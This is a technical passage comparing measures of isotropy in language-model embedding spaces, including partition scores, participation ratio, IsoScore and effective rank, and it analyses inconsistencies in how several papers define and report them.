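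In *CASE*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) used 1,000 random directions to calculate the score for vectors from six sentence encoders. Each vector represents a condition, such as the color of a dress, in light of a particular sentence. They rescaled the vectors to length 1 and scored them with and without first subtracting a vector for the condition alone. Subtraction raised the score of every encoder, and all twelve scores were between 0.84 and 0.96.

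The vectors were not close to isotropic, despite those high scores. The lowest score, 0.84, belongs to a multilingual E5 model whose vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 with their mean. Comparing the directions towards and away from that mean gives a ratio of about 0.17, which is an upper bound on the exact score. With vectors of length 1, the exact score cannot fall below exp(−2), or 0.135. The random estimate has a much higher floor. In 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.90 even if all the vectors were identical.

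The expression exp(−6.5m/√d), with the average cosine to the mean in place of m, reproduces all twelve scores to within 0.01. The estimate therefore rises with the number of dimensions. NV-Embed-v2, with 4,096 dimensions, scored 0.947 with an average cosine of 0.49. A SimCSE model with 768 dimensions scored lower, at 0.930, although its average cosine was only 0.35. Comparing a single encoder before and after subtraction avoids this problem.

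*SemPA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses eigenvectors. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two LLaMA models to prefer accurate paraphrases and compared their sentence vectors with those from the original models. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.53, and fine-tuning gave the highest score for both models. They describe their directions as eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, but they compute them from VᵀV, which includes the mean offset. The covariance matrix of the round cloud in the table has no preferred eigenvectors, so anyone who followed the description literally would get an arbitrary set of 768 perpendicular directions and a score of about 0.3, much like random sampling.

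They also report uniformity, the logarithm of the average of exp(−2‖x − y‖²) over pairs of vectors on the unit sphere. Because ‖x − y‖² equals 2 minus twice the cosine, uniformity is roughly −4 times (1 − average pair cosine) when the cosines vary little. For mean-pooled vectors from LLaMA2-7B, the reported uniformity of −0.76 implies an average pair cosine of about 0.81, so the mean of the unit vectors has length about 0.90. The eigenvector estimate should then be about exp(−0.90), or 0.41, and the reported value is 0.43. The same calculation comes within about 0.02 of the other five scores. This suggests that the partition scores were also computed from vectors of length 1 and mostly reflect the mean offset.

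The mean-pooled LLaMA2-7B vectors and the E5 vectors in *CASE* thus have about the same offset, but their published scores are 0.43 and 0.84. The choice of directions alone could explain the difference.

### Spread instead of extremes

A variant replaces the minimum and maximum with the standard deviation of Z. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, attribute it to Wang and colleagues (2020). It uses the values of Z at the d eigenvectors w₁ to w_d of VᵀV:

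A = (standard deviation of Z(w₁), …, Z(w_d)) / (mean of the same values)

A is 0 when all the values are equal and grows as they spread out. Ait-Saada and Nadif use 1/A, which has no upper limit, as an isotropy score. Unlike the ratio of extremes, A takes every eigenvector into account.

But A depends heavily on the signs of the eigenvectors, which are arbitrary. For the cloud in the table, 767 of the 768 values of Z are equal. If the remaining eigenvector points towards the mean, its value of Z is exp(5), or 148, times the others, and A is 4.5. If it points away from the mean, its value is 0.007 times the others, and A is 0.036. The same vectors can get an isotropy score 1/A of either 0.2 or 28. Using both signs of each eigenvector, or averaging Z(c) and Z(−c), would remove this dependence on sign.

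In practice, the measures can still be strongly correlated. Ait-Saada and Nadif compared them in 80 combinations of model, layer choice, dataset and transformation. On the document collections themselves, the ratio score had a correlation of 0.95 with 1/A and 0.96 with a score based on the average pair cosine.

### The softmax denominator

The best case for the partition function is the unembedding matrix, because the model itself computes a sum of this form. The softmax function turns the token scores h·w, called logits, into probabilities, where h is the last hidden state and w is a token's row:

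probability of a token = exp(h·w) / Z(h)

Here Z(h) sums exp(h·w) over all the rows. Dependence on scale is appropriate here because longer rows produce larger differences between logits and more confident predictions. If Z, the denominator, is the same for every h, a program can also calculate a token's probability from its own logit without summing over the vocabulary. Arora and colleagues note that ignoring the denominator, or treating it as constant, is known to work well and greatly simplifies training.

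The argument is weaker for the mean offset. If every row contains the same vector μ, then every logit includes h·μ, and exp(h·μ) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. A shared offset therefore has no effect on the model's probabilities, however much it lowers the partition score.

The offset changes the size of the logits, which can make training unstable even though the probabilities stay the same. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes how overly large logits can cause spikes in the training loss or slow divergence. One standard remedy, z-loss, adds a penalty proportional to the square of log Z. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) identifies anisotropic unembedding rows as an important cause of the problem. In its small-scale experiments, centring the rows worked better than z-loss and about as well as capping the logits.

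A partition score near 1 also does not guarantee that the softmax denominator is nearly constant, because the score uses vectors c of length 1 and hidden states do not have length 1. Most transformers normalize the last hidden state. If the adjustable parameters of layer normalization are at their neutral values, a state with 768 coordinates has a length of √768, or 27.7. Suppose the rows form a round cloud whose offset gives an exact partition score of 0.95. For vectors c of length 27.7, the ratio of the smallest to the largest Z(c) is then 0.95 to the power of 27.7, or 0.24.

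The score can also change when the model's output does not. In Pythia models, the final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift, so doubling all the gains and shifts while halving the unembedding matrix leaves every logit the same. Machina and Mercer calculated partition scores of 0.73 to 0.82 for the unembedding matrices of Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, compared with at most 0.52 in earlier work. If a score of 0.73 is due to the mean offset, halving the matrix raises it to about 0.85. Evaluating Z at a sample of the model's hidden states would avoid this problem, because Z would then depend only on the logits. It would also restrict the test to directions and lengths that occur in use.

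### Hidden states have no such denominator

Researchers also apply the score to sets of hidden states. Z(c) then sums over the tokens in a corpus, with a single vector c in place of a vocabulary row. The output layer never computes such a sum, because it combines one hidden state with all the vocabulary rows.

*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) treats hidden states and output vectors as sharing a space because the softmax multiplies them together, and argues that adjusting either set can make the output distribution isotropic. However, the isotropy of the hidden states cannot be inferred from that of the output vectors. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every hidden state and halving the first coordinate of every output vector leaves all logits unchanged, but stretches the set of hidden states along that coordinate and compresses the set of output vectors.

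Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens, includes a sum over tokens. It compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of tokens in the same text, and a softmax turns the results into weights. But the keys are learned linear transformations of the hidden states, usually after normalization, and each sum covers only one text. The partition score of raw hidden states from many texts therefore describes a different set of vectors. Here too, an offset shared by all the keys cancels in the weights.

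The score depends on the scale of the hidden states, which is a matter of convention when no softmax fixes the length of c. Rescaling every vector to length 1, as Zhang and colleagues did, fixes the scale but discards the length information that distinguishes the partition function from cosine. In many dimensions, if no axis holds a large share of the variance, the exact score of these unit vectors is close to exp(−2√a), where a is the average cosine between pairs of vectors.

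## Isotropy as even variance: principal components, participation ratio and IsoScore

A third view treats isotropy as even variance, so its measures use only the covariance matrix. Rudman and colleagues hold the strictest version of this view, arguing that a score does not measure isotropy if moving the mean changes it. By that standard, neither the average pair cosine nor the partition score measures isotropy.

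These measures start from the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d of the covariance matrix. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the variance shares p₁ to p_d. In an isotropic cloud every share is 1/d, and in a cloud that lies on a line, p₁ is 1. The measures differ in how they summarize distributions of variance between these extremes.

### The first k components

The explained-variance share is p₁ + … + p_k, the fraction of the total variance along the first k components. It equals k/d for an isotropic cloud and 1 for a line.

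In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) used the top component's share (k = 1) as their anisotropy score. They centred batches of at least 4,096 vectors from Wikipedia text and averaged the batch scores for each layer. The share was highest in the middle layers of decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, which generate text from left to right, and varied less across the layers of encoders such as BERT. During the training of two decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the share grew and then levelled off.

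If the top principal component holds 90 percent of the variance, how the other 10 percent is distributed hardly matters. A low share is compatible with very different distributions. In 768 dimensions, for example, the top component can hold 5 percent of the variance whether the variance is confined to 20 directions or spread over all 768.

A larger k covers more of the spectrum, but the choice of k can reverse which of two clouds looks more anisotropic. For example, suppose a "spiked" cloud in 768 dimensions has half its variance along one axis and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 767. A "ten-axis" cloud in the same space has 90 percent of its variance spread evenly over ten axes and 10 percent over the other 758. With k = 1, the spiked cloud looks more anisotropic because its top axis holds 50 percent of the variance, compared with 9 percent for the ten-axis cloud. The order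 reverses at k = 10, where the shares are 51 percent for the spiked cloud and 90 percent for the ten-axis cloud.

Some researchers fix the share of variance instead and report k, the number of components needed to reach it. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined a claim, based on a plot of the first two principal components, that language models' metaphors about time form just two clusters. In their own data on twelve topics, the first two components held only 25 to 41 percent of the variance, and reaching 90 percent took 60 to 110 components.

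Rudman and colleagues take the share of variance explained by the first k of d principal components and divide it by k/d, so that an isotropic cloud scores 1 for any k. A line scores d/k, so its score still depends on k and d. Their reported results do not seem to match this formula. For a two-dimensional cloud whose top component holds 90 percent of the variance, they report 0.500, but the formula gives 1.8 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2.

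### Effective numbers of dimensions

The participation ratio avoids the choice of k by using all the eigenvalues:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) = 1 / (p₁² + … + p_d²)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is k. The four vectors in the first section have eigenvalues 4 and 1, so their PR is 25/17, or about 1.47.

The participation ratio can be computed without finding eigenvalues. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) gives the equivalent form tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of Σ² is the sum of the squared entries of Σ. For the four vectors, tr(Σ) is 5 and tr(Σ²) is 2.5² + 2.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² = 17.

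1/PR is the average squared dot product between the centred vectors, divided by the square of their average squared length. When the vectors all have the same length, this equals their average squared cosine, as it did for the unit vectors earlier.

Effective rank is another count, based on the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − … − p_d log p_d)

Effective rank also equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For variance shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 1.65. It is never smaller than the participation ratio, because the logarithm gives small shares more weight than squaring does. For example, if a thousand directions each have a share of 0.0005, they together hold half the variance but add only 0.00025 to the sum of squares, while adding 3.8 to the entropy.

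One large share of the variance therefore limits PR severely. The sum of squares is at least p₁², so PR cannot exceed 1/p₁². If half the variance lies along one axis, PR is at most 4, however many dimensions the space has. The effective rank can still reach 2√(d − 1), which is about 55 in 768 dimensions and 200 in 10,000.

### IsoScore step by step

IsoScore compares the variances along the principal components with those of an isotropic cloud. The numbers in brackets are for the four vectors with eigenvalues 4 and 1.

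1. Rotate the cloud so that the coordinate axes are its principal components. The covariance matrix is now diagonal.
2. Take the diagonal as the variance vector. (4, 1)
3. Rescale this vector to length √d, the length of the all-ones vector. (1.37, 0.34)
4. Measure its distance from the all-ones vector and divide by the largest possible distance, √(2(d − √d)). The result is the isotropy defect δ. (0.755/1.082 = 0.70)
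5. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions used, k = (d − δ²(d − √d))²/d. (1.47)
6. Rescale k linearly so that 1 becomes 0 and d becomes 1. (0.47)

The conversion in step 5 comes from clouds with equal variance in k dimensions and zero variance in the rest. Rudman and colleagues calculated the defect of such a cloud and inverted the formula to get k from the defect. They assume that a given defect corresponds to the same number of dimensions in all other clouds, and they call the result a heuristic.

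### The steps reduce to the participation ratio

The 1.47 in step 5 is the participation ratio, and the match is exact for every cloud. Let T be the sum of the eigenvalues and L the length of the variance vector, so that PR = T²/L². After step 3, the variance vector and the all-ones vector both have squared length d. Their dot product is √d · T/L, or √(d·PR). The squared distance between them is

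d + d − 2√(d·PR) = 2(d − √(d·PR))

Dividing by 2(d − √d) gives the squared defect:

δ² = (d − √(d·PR)) / (d − √d)

In step 5, the expression d − δ²(d − √d) therefore equals √(d·PR). Squaring it and dividing by d leaves PR. Step 6 then gives

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

The first step's rotation is unnecessary because PR can be computed from the traces. Counting the dimensions used also requires no heuristic assumption, although "dimensions used" now means only the participation ratio.

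Rudman and colleagues' own figures agree with the formula. They report the number of dimensions used for samples from three two-dimensional Gaussians:

| Variances | Reported dimensions | PR of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.9996 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.6105 | 1.6 |
| 75 and 1 | 1.0281 | 1.0267 |

Samples of a few thousand points would produce differences of this size. For a Gaussian with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the formula gives an IsoScore of 0.220. The reported score for a sample of 100,000 points is 0.216. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, which is larger than usual, but a sample correlation of 0.803 would account for it.

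Other studies report the two quantities as if they were different. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) lists IsoScore and participation ratio in separate columns for nineteen encoders. For SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which has 4,096 coordinates, both values are 0.028. The participation ratio is evidently given as a fraction of d, so the unnormalized PR is about 115 and the two values should differ by only 0.0002. The table also gives the top dimension's share of variance as 0.5 percent. "Dimension" must mean a coordinate here, because the top principal component's share is at least 1/PR, or 0.9 percent.

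*Isotropy and Geometry of Pretrained Protein LMs* (2025) converts IsoScore to a number of "effectively used dimensions" by multiplying the score by d − 1 and adding 1. The result is the participation ratio (PR), though the paper doesn't use that name. ProtBERT, a model of protein sequences with 1,024 coordinates, has an IsoScore of 0.00166 and thus a PR of 2.7, which the study rounds to 3. In portfolio theory, *Basis Immunity* (2025) shows that a different isotropy penalty, on investment allocations, becomes a function of a participation ratio once the level of risk is fixed.

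PR is never below 1, so the identity also means that, by their own count, Rudman and colleagues cannot be right that GPT and GPT-2 do not use even a single dimension. The same identity holds for IsoScore*, a trainable variant from *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), because IsoScore* keeps the same normalizing steps and changes only how the covariance matrix is estimated.

### One spectrum, opposite verdicts

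IsoScore and PR always rank clouds of the same dimension identically, so any disagreement between them can only come from dividing by d. PR and effective rank can disagree even when the dimension is the same, as the spiked cloud and the ten-axis cloud show. The last row of the table uses the entropy score, log(effective rank)/log(d), which also runs from 0 for a line to 1 for an isotropic cloud.

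| Measure | Spiked cloud | Ten-axis cloud | More isotropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top component | 50% | 9% | ten-axis |
| Share of first ten components | 51% | 90% | spiked |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 12.3 | ten-axis |
| IsoScore | 0.004 | 0.015 | ten-axis |
| Effective rank | 55 | 21 | spiked |
| Entropy score | 0.60 | 0.46 | spiked |

PR mostly reflects the directions that hold large shares of the variance, while effective rank is also sensitive to the many directions that hold a little. PR is therefore better suited to measuring how strongly a few directions influence squared dot products. Effective rank is more useful for checking whether the remaining directions hold almost no variance.

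The logarithm in the entropy score widens the gap further. A cloud that spreads its variance evenly over 28 of 768 dimensions has a PR and an effective rank of 28. Its IsoScore is 0.035, but its entropy score is 0.50. A reader who takes 0.50 to mean that half the dimensions are in use would overestimate the number by a factor of 14.

### Formulas that share a name

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied the unembedding matrices of 108 small language models. Their paper, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, prints the entropy score under the name IsoScore. The formula is 1 − D/log(d), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the variance shares from equal shares. D equals log(d) minus the entropy of the variance shares, so the formula reduces to that entropy divided by log(d). On the spiked cloud, the formula gives 0.60, about 150 times the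 IsoScore defined by Rudman and colleagues.

The values in their tables still probably come from the original formula. For a model with 768 dimensions, they report an effective rank of 84.6 percent of the maximum and an IsoScore of 0.08. If both numbers come from the same spectrum, the entropy score could not be lower than about 0.34, whereas the original IsoScore could be 0.08, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 62.

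Their effective rank differs from the one defined above. They calculate the shares from the singular values of the matrix, which correspond to standard deviations. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are variances. Both groups cite the same 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli. Using standard deviations instead of variances makes the shares much more equal, which raises the effective rank of the spiked cloud from 55 to 708, or 92 percent of the maximum.

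Kulkarni and colleagues also do not centre the matrix before taking singular values, so the mean offset counts as one more direction and can lower PR drastically. For example, a round cloud in 768 dimensions may have a mean offset large enough to give an average pair cosine of 0.5. Without centring, half of the summed squares lie along the mean, the spectrum is nearly that of the spiked cloud, and PR is 4 instead of 768. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* uses the name PR for both versions, centring hidden activations first but using the raw singular values for weight matrices.

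*A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) departs further from the usual definition. It studies the vectors used to specify what an image generator should draw, and replaces the eigenvalues with the absolute values of a single vector's coordinates. The result describes how many of that vector's coordinates are large, so it depends on the choice of axes. For example, (1, 0) has a value of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees raises the value to 2. The measure also has little to do with how spread out a set of vectors is. One model, X-MDPT, scores 496 out of a possible 1,024 even though its vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

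Rottach and colleagues measured 27 text embedding models and found a strong negative correlation between IsoScore and effective rank. Both measures are computed from the same spectrum, but they can move in opposite directions because IsoScore is nearly PR divided by d, while effective rank is a count, and the models range from 384 to 4,096 dimensions. If larger models use more directions but a smaller fraction of those available, effective rank rises and IsoScore falls. They conclude that more dimensions lead to more anisotropic spaces, which is true of the fraction of directions used but need not be true of the number.

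Their appendix misplaces a bracket in the IsoScore formula. As printed, the formula would give an isotropic cloud in 768 dimensions a score of about 549,000. Rudman is a co-author, so the error is most likely in the text and not in the calculations.

*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) presents IsoScore's common scale from 0 to 1 for spaces with different numbers of dimensions as an advantage. However, spaces with equal scores can have very different numbers of effective dimensions. A score of 0.1 corresponds to 39 effective dimensions out of 384 but 410 out of 4,096. Reporting PR and d alongside the score would avoid this ambiguity.

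### Origin, units and axes

The best argument for the covariance view is that its measures do not depend on arbitrary choices. Shifting the cloud, rotating it or multiplying every vector by the same number leaves the variance shares unchanged.

These measures can therefore show how a model uses its space, separately from how far the cloud has drifted from the origin. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, for example, computes IsoScore from 5,000 tokens per layer to measure "global space utilisation", alongside the average cosine.

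PR is independent of units only if all the axes share the same unit. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1 have a PR of 1.02, but measuring the first in units ten times larger raises it to 2. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which compares people's answers to 15 survey questions with answers generated by language models, avoids this problem by standardizing each question first, so PR is computed from the correlation matrix. Whether to standardize hidden states is less clear, because a transformer's normalization layers can rescale individual coordinates and the next layer can undo the change. Standardizing would remove such differences, but it would also hide a coordinate whose variance dominates the dot products. The result would again depend on the axes, since rotating a cloud before standardizing its coordinates can change its correlation matrix.

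Measures that are unaffected by scale are also unaffected by how tightly the vectors cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 language models for 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics and turned each response into a vector. Within a model, the metaphors about time had the highest average cosine of any topic, 0.854, so time was the least diverse topic by that measure. It was the most diverse by the participation ratio of the centred vectors and the second most diverse by effective rank. About four in five responses compared time to a river, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions. The researchers therefore used neither the participation ratio nor effective rank to rank topics by diversity.

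### Different shapes with the same covariance

In an appendix, Rudman and colleagues plot samples from uniform, Poisson, Student's t and chi-square distributions. Each distribution has a covariance matrix proportional to the identity and an IsoScore of 1, but the point clouds look very different.

A point cloud with only one degree of freedom can get a perfect IsoScore. Let t be an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle, and give each point the coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 384t and sin 384t. The points lie on one closed curve, but all 768 coordinates have variance 1/2 and no two are correlated, so the IsoScore is 1. The IsoScore is also 1 for 769 equally sized tight clusters at the corners of a regular simplex, the generalization of a triangle, because they have equal variance in all 768 dimensions.

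Intrinsic dimension captures this difference by estimating how many numbers are needed to locate a point within a cloud. Razzhigaev and colleagues estimated it from the ratio of the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours. With enough points, the estimate for the closed curve would be about 1. In the decoders they studied, intrinsic dimension first rose during training and then fell, while the top component's share rose and levelled off. The two measures respond to different features of a cloud, so neither trend follows from the other.

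Covariance can also misrepresent most of a cloud because it squares deviations from the mean, which gives distant points a lot of weight. Suppose 99 percent of the vectors form a perfectly round cloud in 768 dimensions, and the other 1 percent form an equally round cloud displaced along one axis by ten times the vectors' typical length. About half of the total variance is then on that axis, and the IsoScore drops from 1 to 0.004, even though 99 percent of the vectors are still spread evenly in every direction.

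## Which properties a measure of isotropy should have

One way to choose between measures is to check which of them have the properties a good measure needs. Rudman and colleagues list six such properties. They write that all six follow from the mathematical definition of isotropy, and that a score lacking any one of them does not measure isotropy. They tested five scores on artificial point clouds with known covariance matrices, and only IsoScore passed every test.

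The paper that proposes the six properties defines isotropy as equal variance in every direction, which makes it "strictly a property of the covariance matrix". *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* keeps this definition. Two of the properties follow from it but not from the other definitions of isotropy. The remaining four depend less on the choice of definition, and some of them are strong reasons not to use the average pairwise cosine as a measure.

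### The six tests

Except in the last test, every cloud is a sample of 100,000 points from a Gaussian distribution.

- Indifference to the mean: in ten dimensions, with the identity as covariance matrix, the mean of every coordinate rises from 0 to 20. The score should stay at 1.
- Indifference to scale: in five dimensions, every coordinate has a mean of 3 and the covariance matrix is λ times the identity, with λ rising from 1 to 25. The score should again stay at 1.
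- Response to one growing variance: a centred cloud in ten dimensions has nine variances of 1, while the tenth grows from 1 to 75. The score should fall steadily towards 0.
- Rotation: a centred cloud in the plane has variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Rotating it by 120 or 240 degrees, or aligning its principal components with the axes, should not change the score.
- Number of dimensions used: in 25 dimensions, k variances are 1 and the others 0. The score should rise linearly with k, from 0 to 1. A companion test checks that round clouds in 2 to 100 dimensions all score close to 1.
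- Stability under a mixture: 1,000 points lie on a line in three-dimensional space, and a round Gaussian ball adds up to 150,000 more. The score should rise from 0 to 1 and pass 0.5 when line and ball have equally many points. Rudman and colleagues call this the "skewered meatball" test.

Alongside IsoScore, they tested the average pair cosine (as 1 minus its absolute value, so that 1 means isotropic), the partition score estimated from eigenvectors, and the explained-variance share divided by k/d. The fifth score is intrinsic dimension divided by d, which they estimated by maximum likelihood. The revised version of their paper, from 2022, gives these results:

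| Test | IsoScore | Average pair cosine | Partition score | Intrinsic dimension | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Scale | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| One growing variance | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Rotation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Dimensions used | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Mixture | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |

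The 2021 version gave three of these marks as failures: intrinsic dimension on the mean test, explained variance on the scale test and the partition score on the mixture test. The first two changes make sense, because moving a cloud of points doesn't change the distances between them, and multiplying a covariance matrix by a number doesn't change the variance shares. The mark for the mixture test is harder to judge because it depends on the length of the line.

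### Mean and scale

In the mean test, when every coordinate has a mean of 1, the average pair cosine is already about 0.5 and the exact partition score has dropped from 1 to 0.002. Nobody disputes these results, but researchers disagree about whether the changes are errors.

If isotropy is defined by directions from the origin, a round ball of points becomes less isotropic as it moves away from the origin, because its points then lie in a preferred direction. A test for this definition could therefore require the score to fall as the ball moves away. The average pair cosine and the exact partition score would pass this test, and IsoScore would fail it. The test follows from defining isotropy as uniform directions, or as invariance under rotations about the origin, just as strictly as the mean test follows from defining it as even variance.

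Suppose a round cloud of vectors is centred at a distance of 5 from the origin and shrinks towards its centre. The vectors become nearly identical and their average cosine approaches 1, but IsoScore stays at 1 until all the points coincide. It is then undefined, and Rudman and colleagues exclude that case. A perfect IsoScore for a nearly collapsed cloud is of little use to someone who ranks raw vectors by cosine.

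Defenders of the covariance view can argue that the offset is irrelevant because it is the same for every vector, so it cannot help to tell one from another, and because a single subtraction removes it. But the second reason would also make most uneven spectra irrelevant, since a linear transformation (whitening) makes all the variances equal as long as none is zero.

A better answer is that centring preserves every difference between two vectors, whereas whitening stretches some differences and shrinks others, along with any noise in them. This supports the mean test for work that uses distances or differences between vectors, but not for work that uses raw cosines, which centring changes.

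The partition score is harder to defend on this point, even for the unembedding matrix. Adding the same vector to every row of that matrix does not change the model's probabilities, so a measure meant to describe those probabilities should ignore the shift. The mean test requires this, but the partition score changes with the shift.

The scale test mostly repeats the mean test. It enlarges the covariance matrix but leaves the mean 6.7 from the origin. The average pair cosine falls from 0.91 at λ = 1 to 0.26 at λ = 25 because the spread grows relative to that distance. A change of units would also scale the mean, leaving every cosine unchanged. The main text of the 2022 version describes this cloud as centred, while the appendix gives the mean of 3. Only the appendix fits the results, since a centred round cloud has an average pair cosine of 0 for every λ.

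For a round Gaussian cloud, the exact partition score depends only on the mean offset, so here it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for every λ. It fails because it is not 1, and the offset is again the cause.

The partition score depends on scale, which a test on a cloud with unequal variances would have shown. That test would be fairer, because multiplying all the vectors by the same constant changes neither whether their directions are uniform nor whether their distribution is rotation invariant. The softmax is the only good reason for a measure to depend on scale.

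### Tests that every definition supports

The definitions of isotropy coincide for a centred Gaussian cloud, so supporters of any of them should accept that a score must fall when one variance grows and must be lower when some dimensions have no variance. A measure of "no preferred direction" also cannot depend on the choice of axes, so the rotation test doesn't favour any definition either.

The average pair cosine fails the test with one growing variance completely. The values below are calculated from the formulas for Gaussian distributions.

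| Largest variance (the other nine are 1) | Average pair cosine | Exact partition score | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| 75 | 0 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.03 |

With a variance of 75, most vectors point roughly one way or the other along a single axis. The average cosine between pairs doesn't detect this, even though its supporters define anisotropy as a non-uniform distribution of directions. This flaw is much more serious than the measure's sensitivity to the mean. Averaging the squared cosines would correct this failure to detect anisotropy.

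The 2022 version loosely states this requirement as a score that should fall as the difference between the largest variance and the average of the rest grows. Taken literally, this contradicts the requirement that a score not depend on scale. Multiplying variances of 2 and 1 by 100 raises the difference from 1 to 100, but the score should stay the same. The two requirements are compatible if the other variances stay fixed, as they do in the test.

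Intrinsic dimension fails for a different reason. It counts the numbers needed to locate a point, and none of the definitions of isotropy are about that count. Rudman and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 75 and 1, for which the estimate is 2.0. The estimate is correct because the ellipse, though narrow, is still locally two-dimensional when there are enough points.

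The explained-variance score fails because it is scaled to rise as the cloud becomes less isotropic. Inverting the top component's share of the variance, p₁, gives a score that falls instead. For the clouds in the test, 1/p₁ falls from 10 towards 1 as the largest variance grows.

In the test of dimensions used, the average pair cosine is 0 whether the cloud fills one dimension or all 25. The exact partition score is only a little better. It depends only on the largest and smallest variances, so it is 0.61 when the cloud fills anywhere from 1 to 24 dimensions and 1 when it fills all 25. A line therefore gets the same score as a cloud that lacks a single dimension.

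Rudman and colleagues also require the score to rise linearly with the number of dimensions the cloud fills, so that a cloud filling half of them scores 0.5. No definition of isotropy implies this, but it is a sensible convention because it makes scores easier to read.

### The rotation result

The partition score's failure on the rotation test is puzzling, because rotating a cloud cannot change the exact score and should not change the estimate from eigenvectors. If every vector in the cloud turns by 120 degrees, the eigenvectors of VᵀV turn with them, so the dot products in Z(c) stay the same. An eigenvector's sign may flip, but for a centred Gaussian cloud Z(c) and Z(−c) differ only by sampling error.

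The cloud in this test has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so the Gaussian formula gives exp(−(1.8 − 0.2)/2), or 0.449, in every position. The published values differ:

| Position of the cloud | Gaussian formula | Formula with rows in place of columns | Reported in 2022 | Reported in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.445 | 0.990 |
| Rotated by 120° | 0.449 | 0.670 | 0.673 | 0.696 |
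| Rotated by 240° | 0.449 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.677 |
| Principal components on the axes | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.599 |

With 100,000 points, sampling error is around 0.003 or 0.004. That covers the gap between 0.449 and 0.445 but comes nowhere near 0.67.

One possible cause is a mix-up of rows and columns. Numerical software usually returns eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix, but a loop over a matrix in Python runs through its rows. After the rotation by 120 degrees, the cloud's long axis lies at 165 degrees and its short axis at 75. If the eigenvector matrix is itself a rotation, its rows lie along lines at 15 and 105 degrees, each 30 degrees from a true eigenvector. The variances along those lines are 1.4 and 0.6, and exp(−(1.4 − 0.6)/2) is 0.670. The cloud rotated by 240 degrees gives the same value.

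The mistake would not show in the other two positions, because the rows of the matrix lie along the same lines as the eigenvectors. For the original cloud, both lie on the two diagonals. When the principal components lie on the coordinate axes, so do the rows.

This reproduces all four values from 2022 to within sampling error, but it is still a conjecture about the cause, and it does not explain the values from 2021. It also assumes that the software returned particular signs. If one column had the opposite sign, the matrix would be a reflection. Reflection matrices in two dimensions are symmetric, so its rows would be the same as its columns.

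Whatever the explanation, the partition score should not be counted as failing this test. Rudman and colleagues write that the score would be constant if anyone could solve the optimization exactly, and they attribute the problem to the approximation, which depends on the basis. For this cloud, a correct version of the approximation is also constant.

### The ball and the line

The mixture test reasonably assumes that a small group of unusual points should not decide the score. The target of 0.5 for equal numbers of points is harder to justify, because IsoScore depends on variances, which the numbers of points don't determine.

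Suppose the ball has variance s along each axis, and the line runs through its centre with variance v. With equally many points in each, the variances of the mixture are (s + v)/2, s/2 and s/2. In three dimensions an IsoScore of 0.5 means a participation ratio of 2, so

(3s + v)² / ((s + v)² + 2s²) = 2

The only positive solution is v = 3s. If the line's variance equals the ball's variance along each axis, IsoScore is 0.83 instead, and if it is ten times as large, IsoScore is 0.19. The paper's appendix gives the number of points on the line but not the line's variance.

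For other proportions, IsoScore is 0.5 when the number of points on the line times v equals three times the number in the ball times s. If the line's standard deviation is about 17 times the ball's, having one percent of the points on the line is therefore enough to halve the score. So IsoScore doesn't have the stability property in general.

The partition score has a similar problem. If s is 1 and the line's points are Gaussian, the exact score with equal numbers is 0.80 when v is 1 and 0.43 when v is 3. Whether that counts as a pass depends on the threshold the tester chooses.

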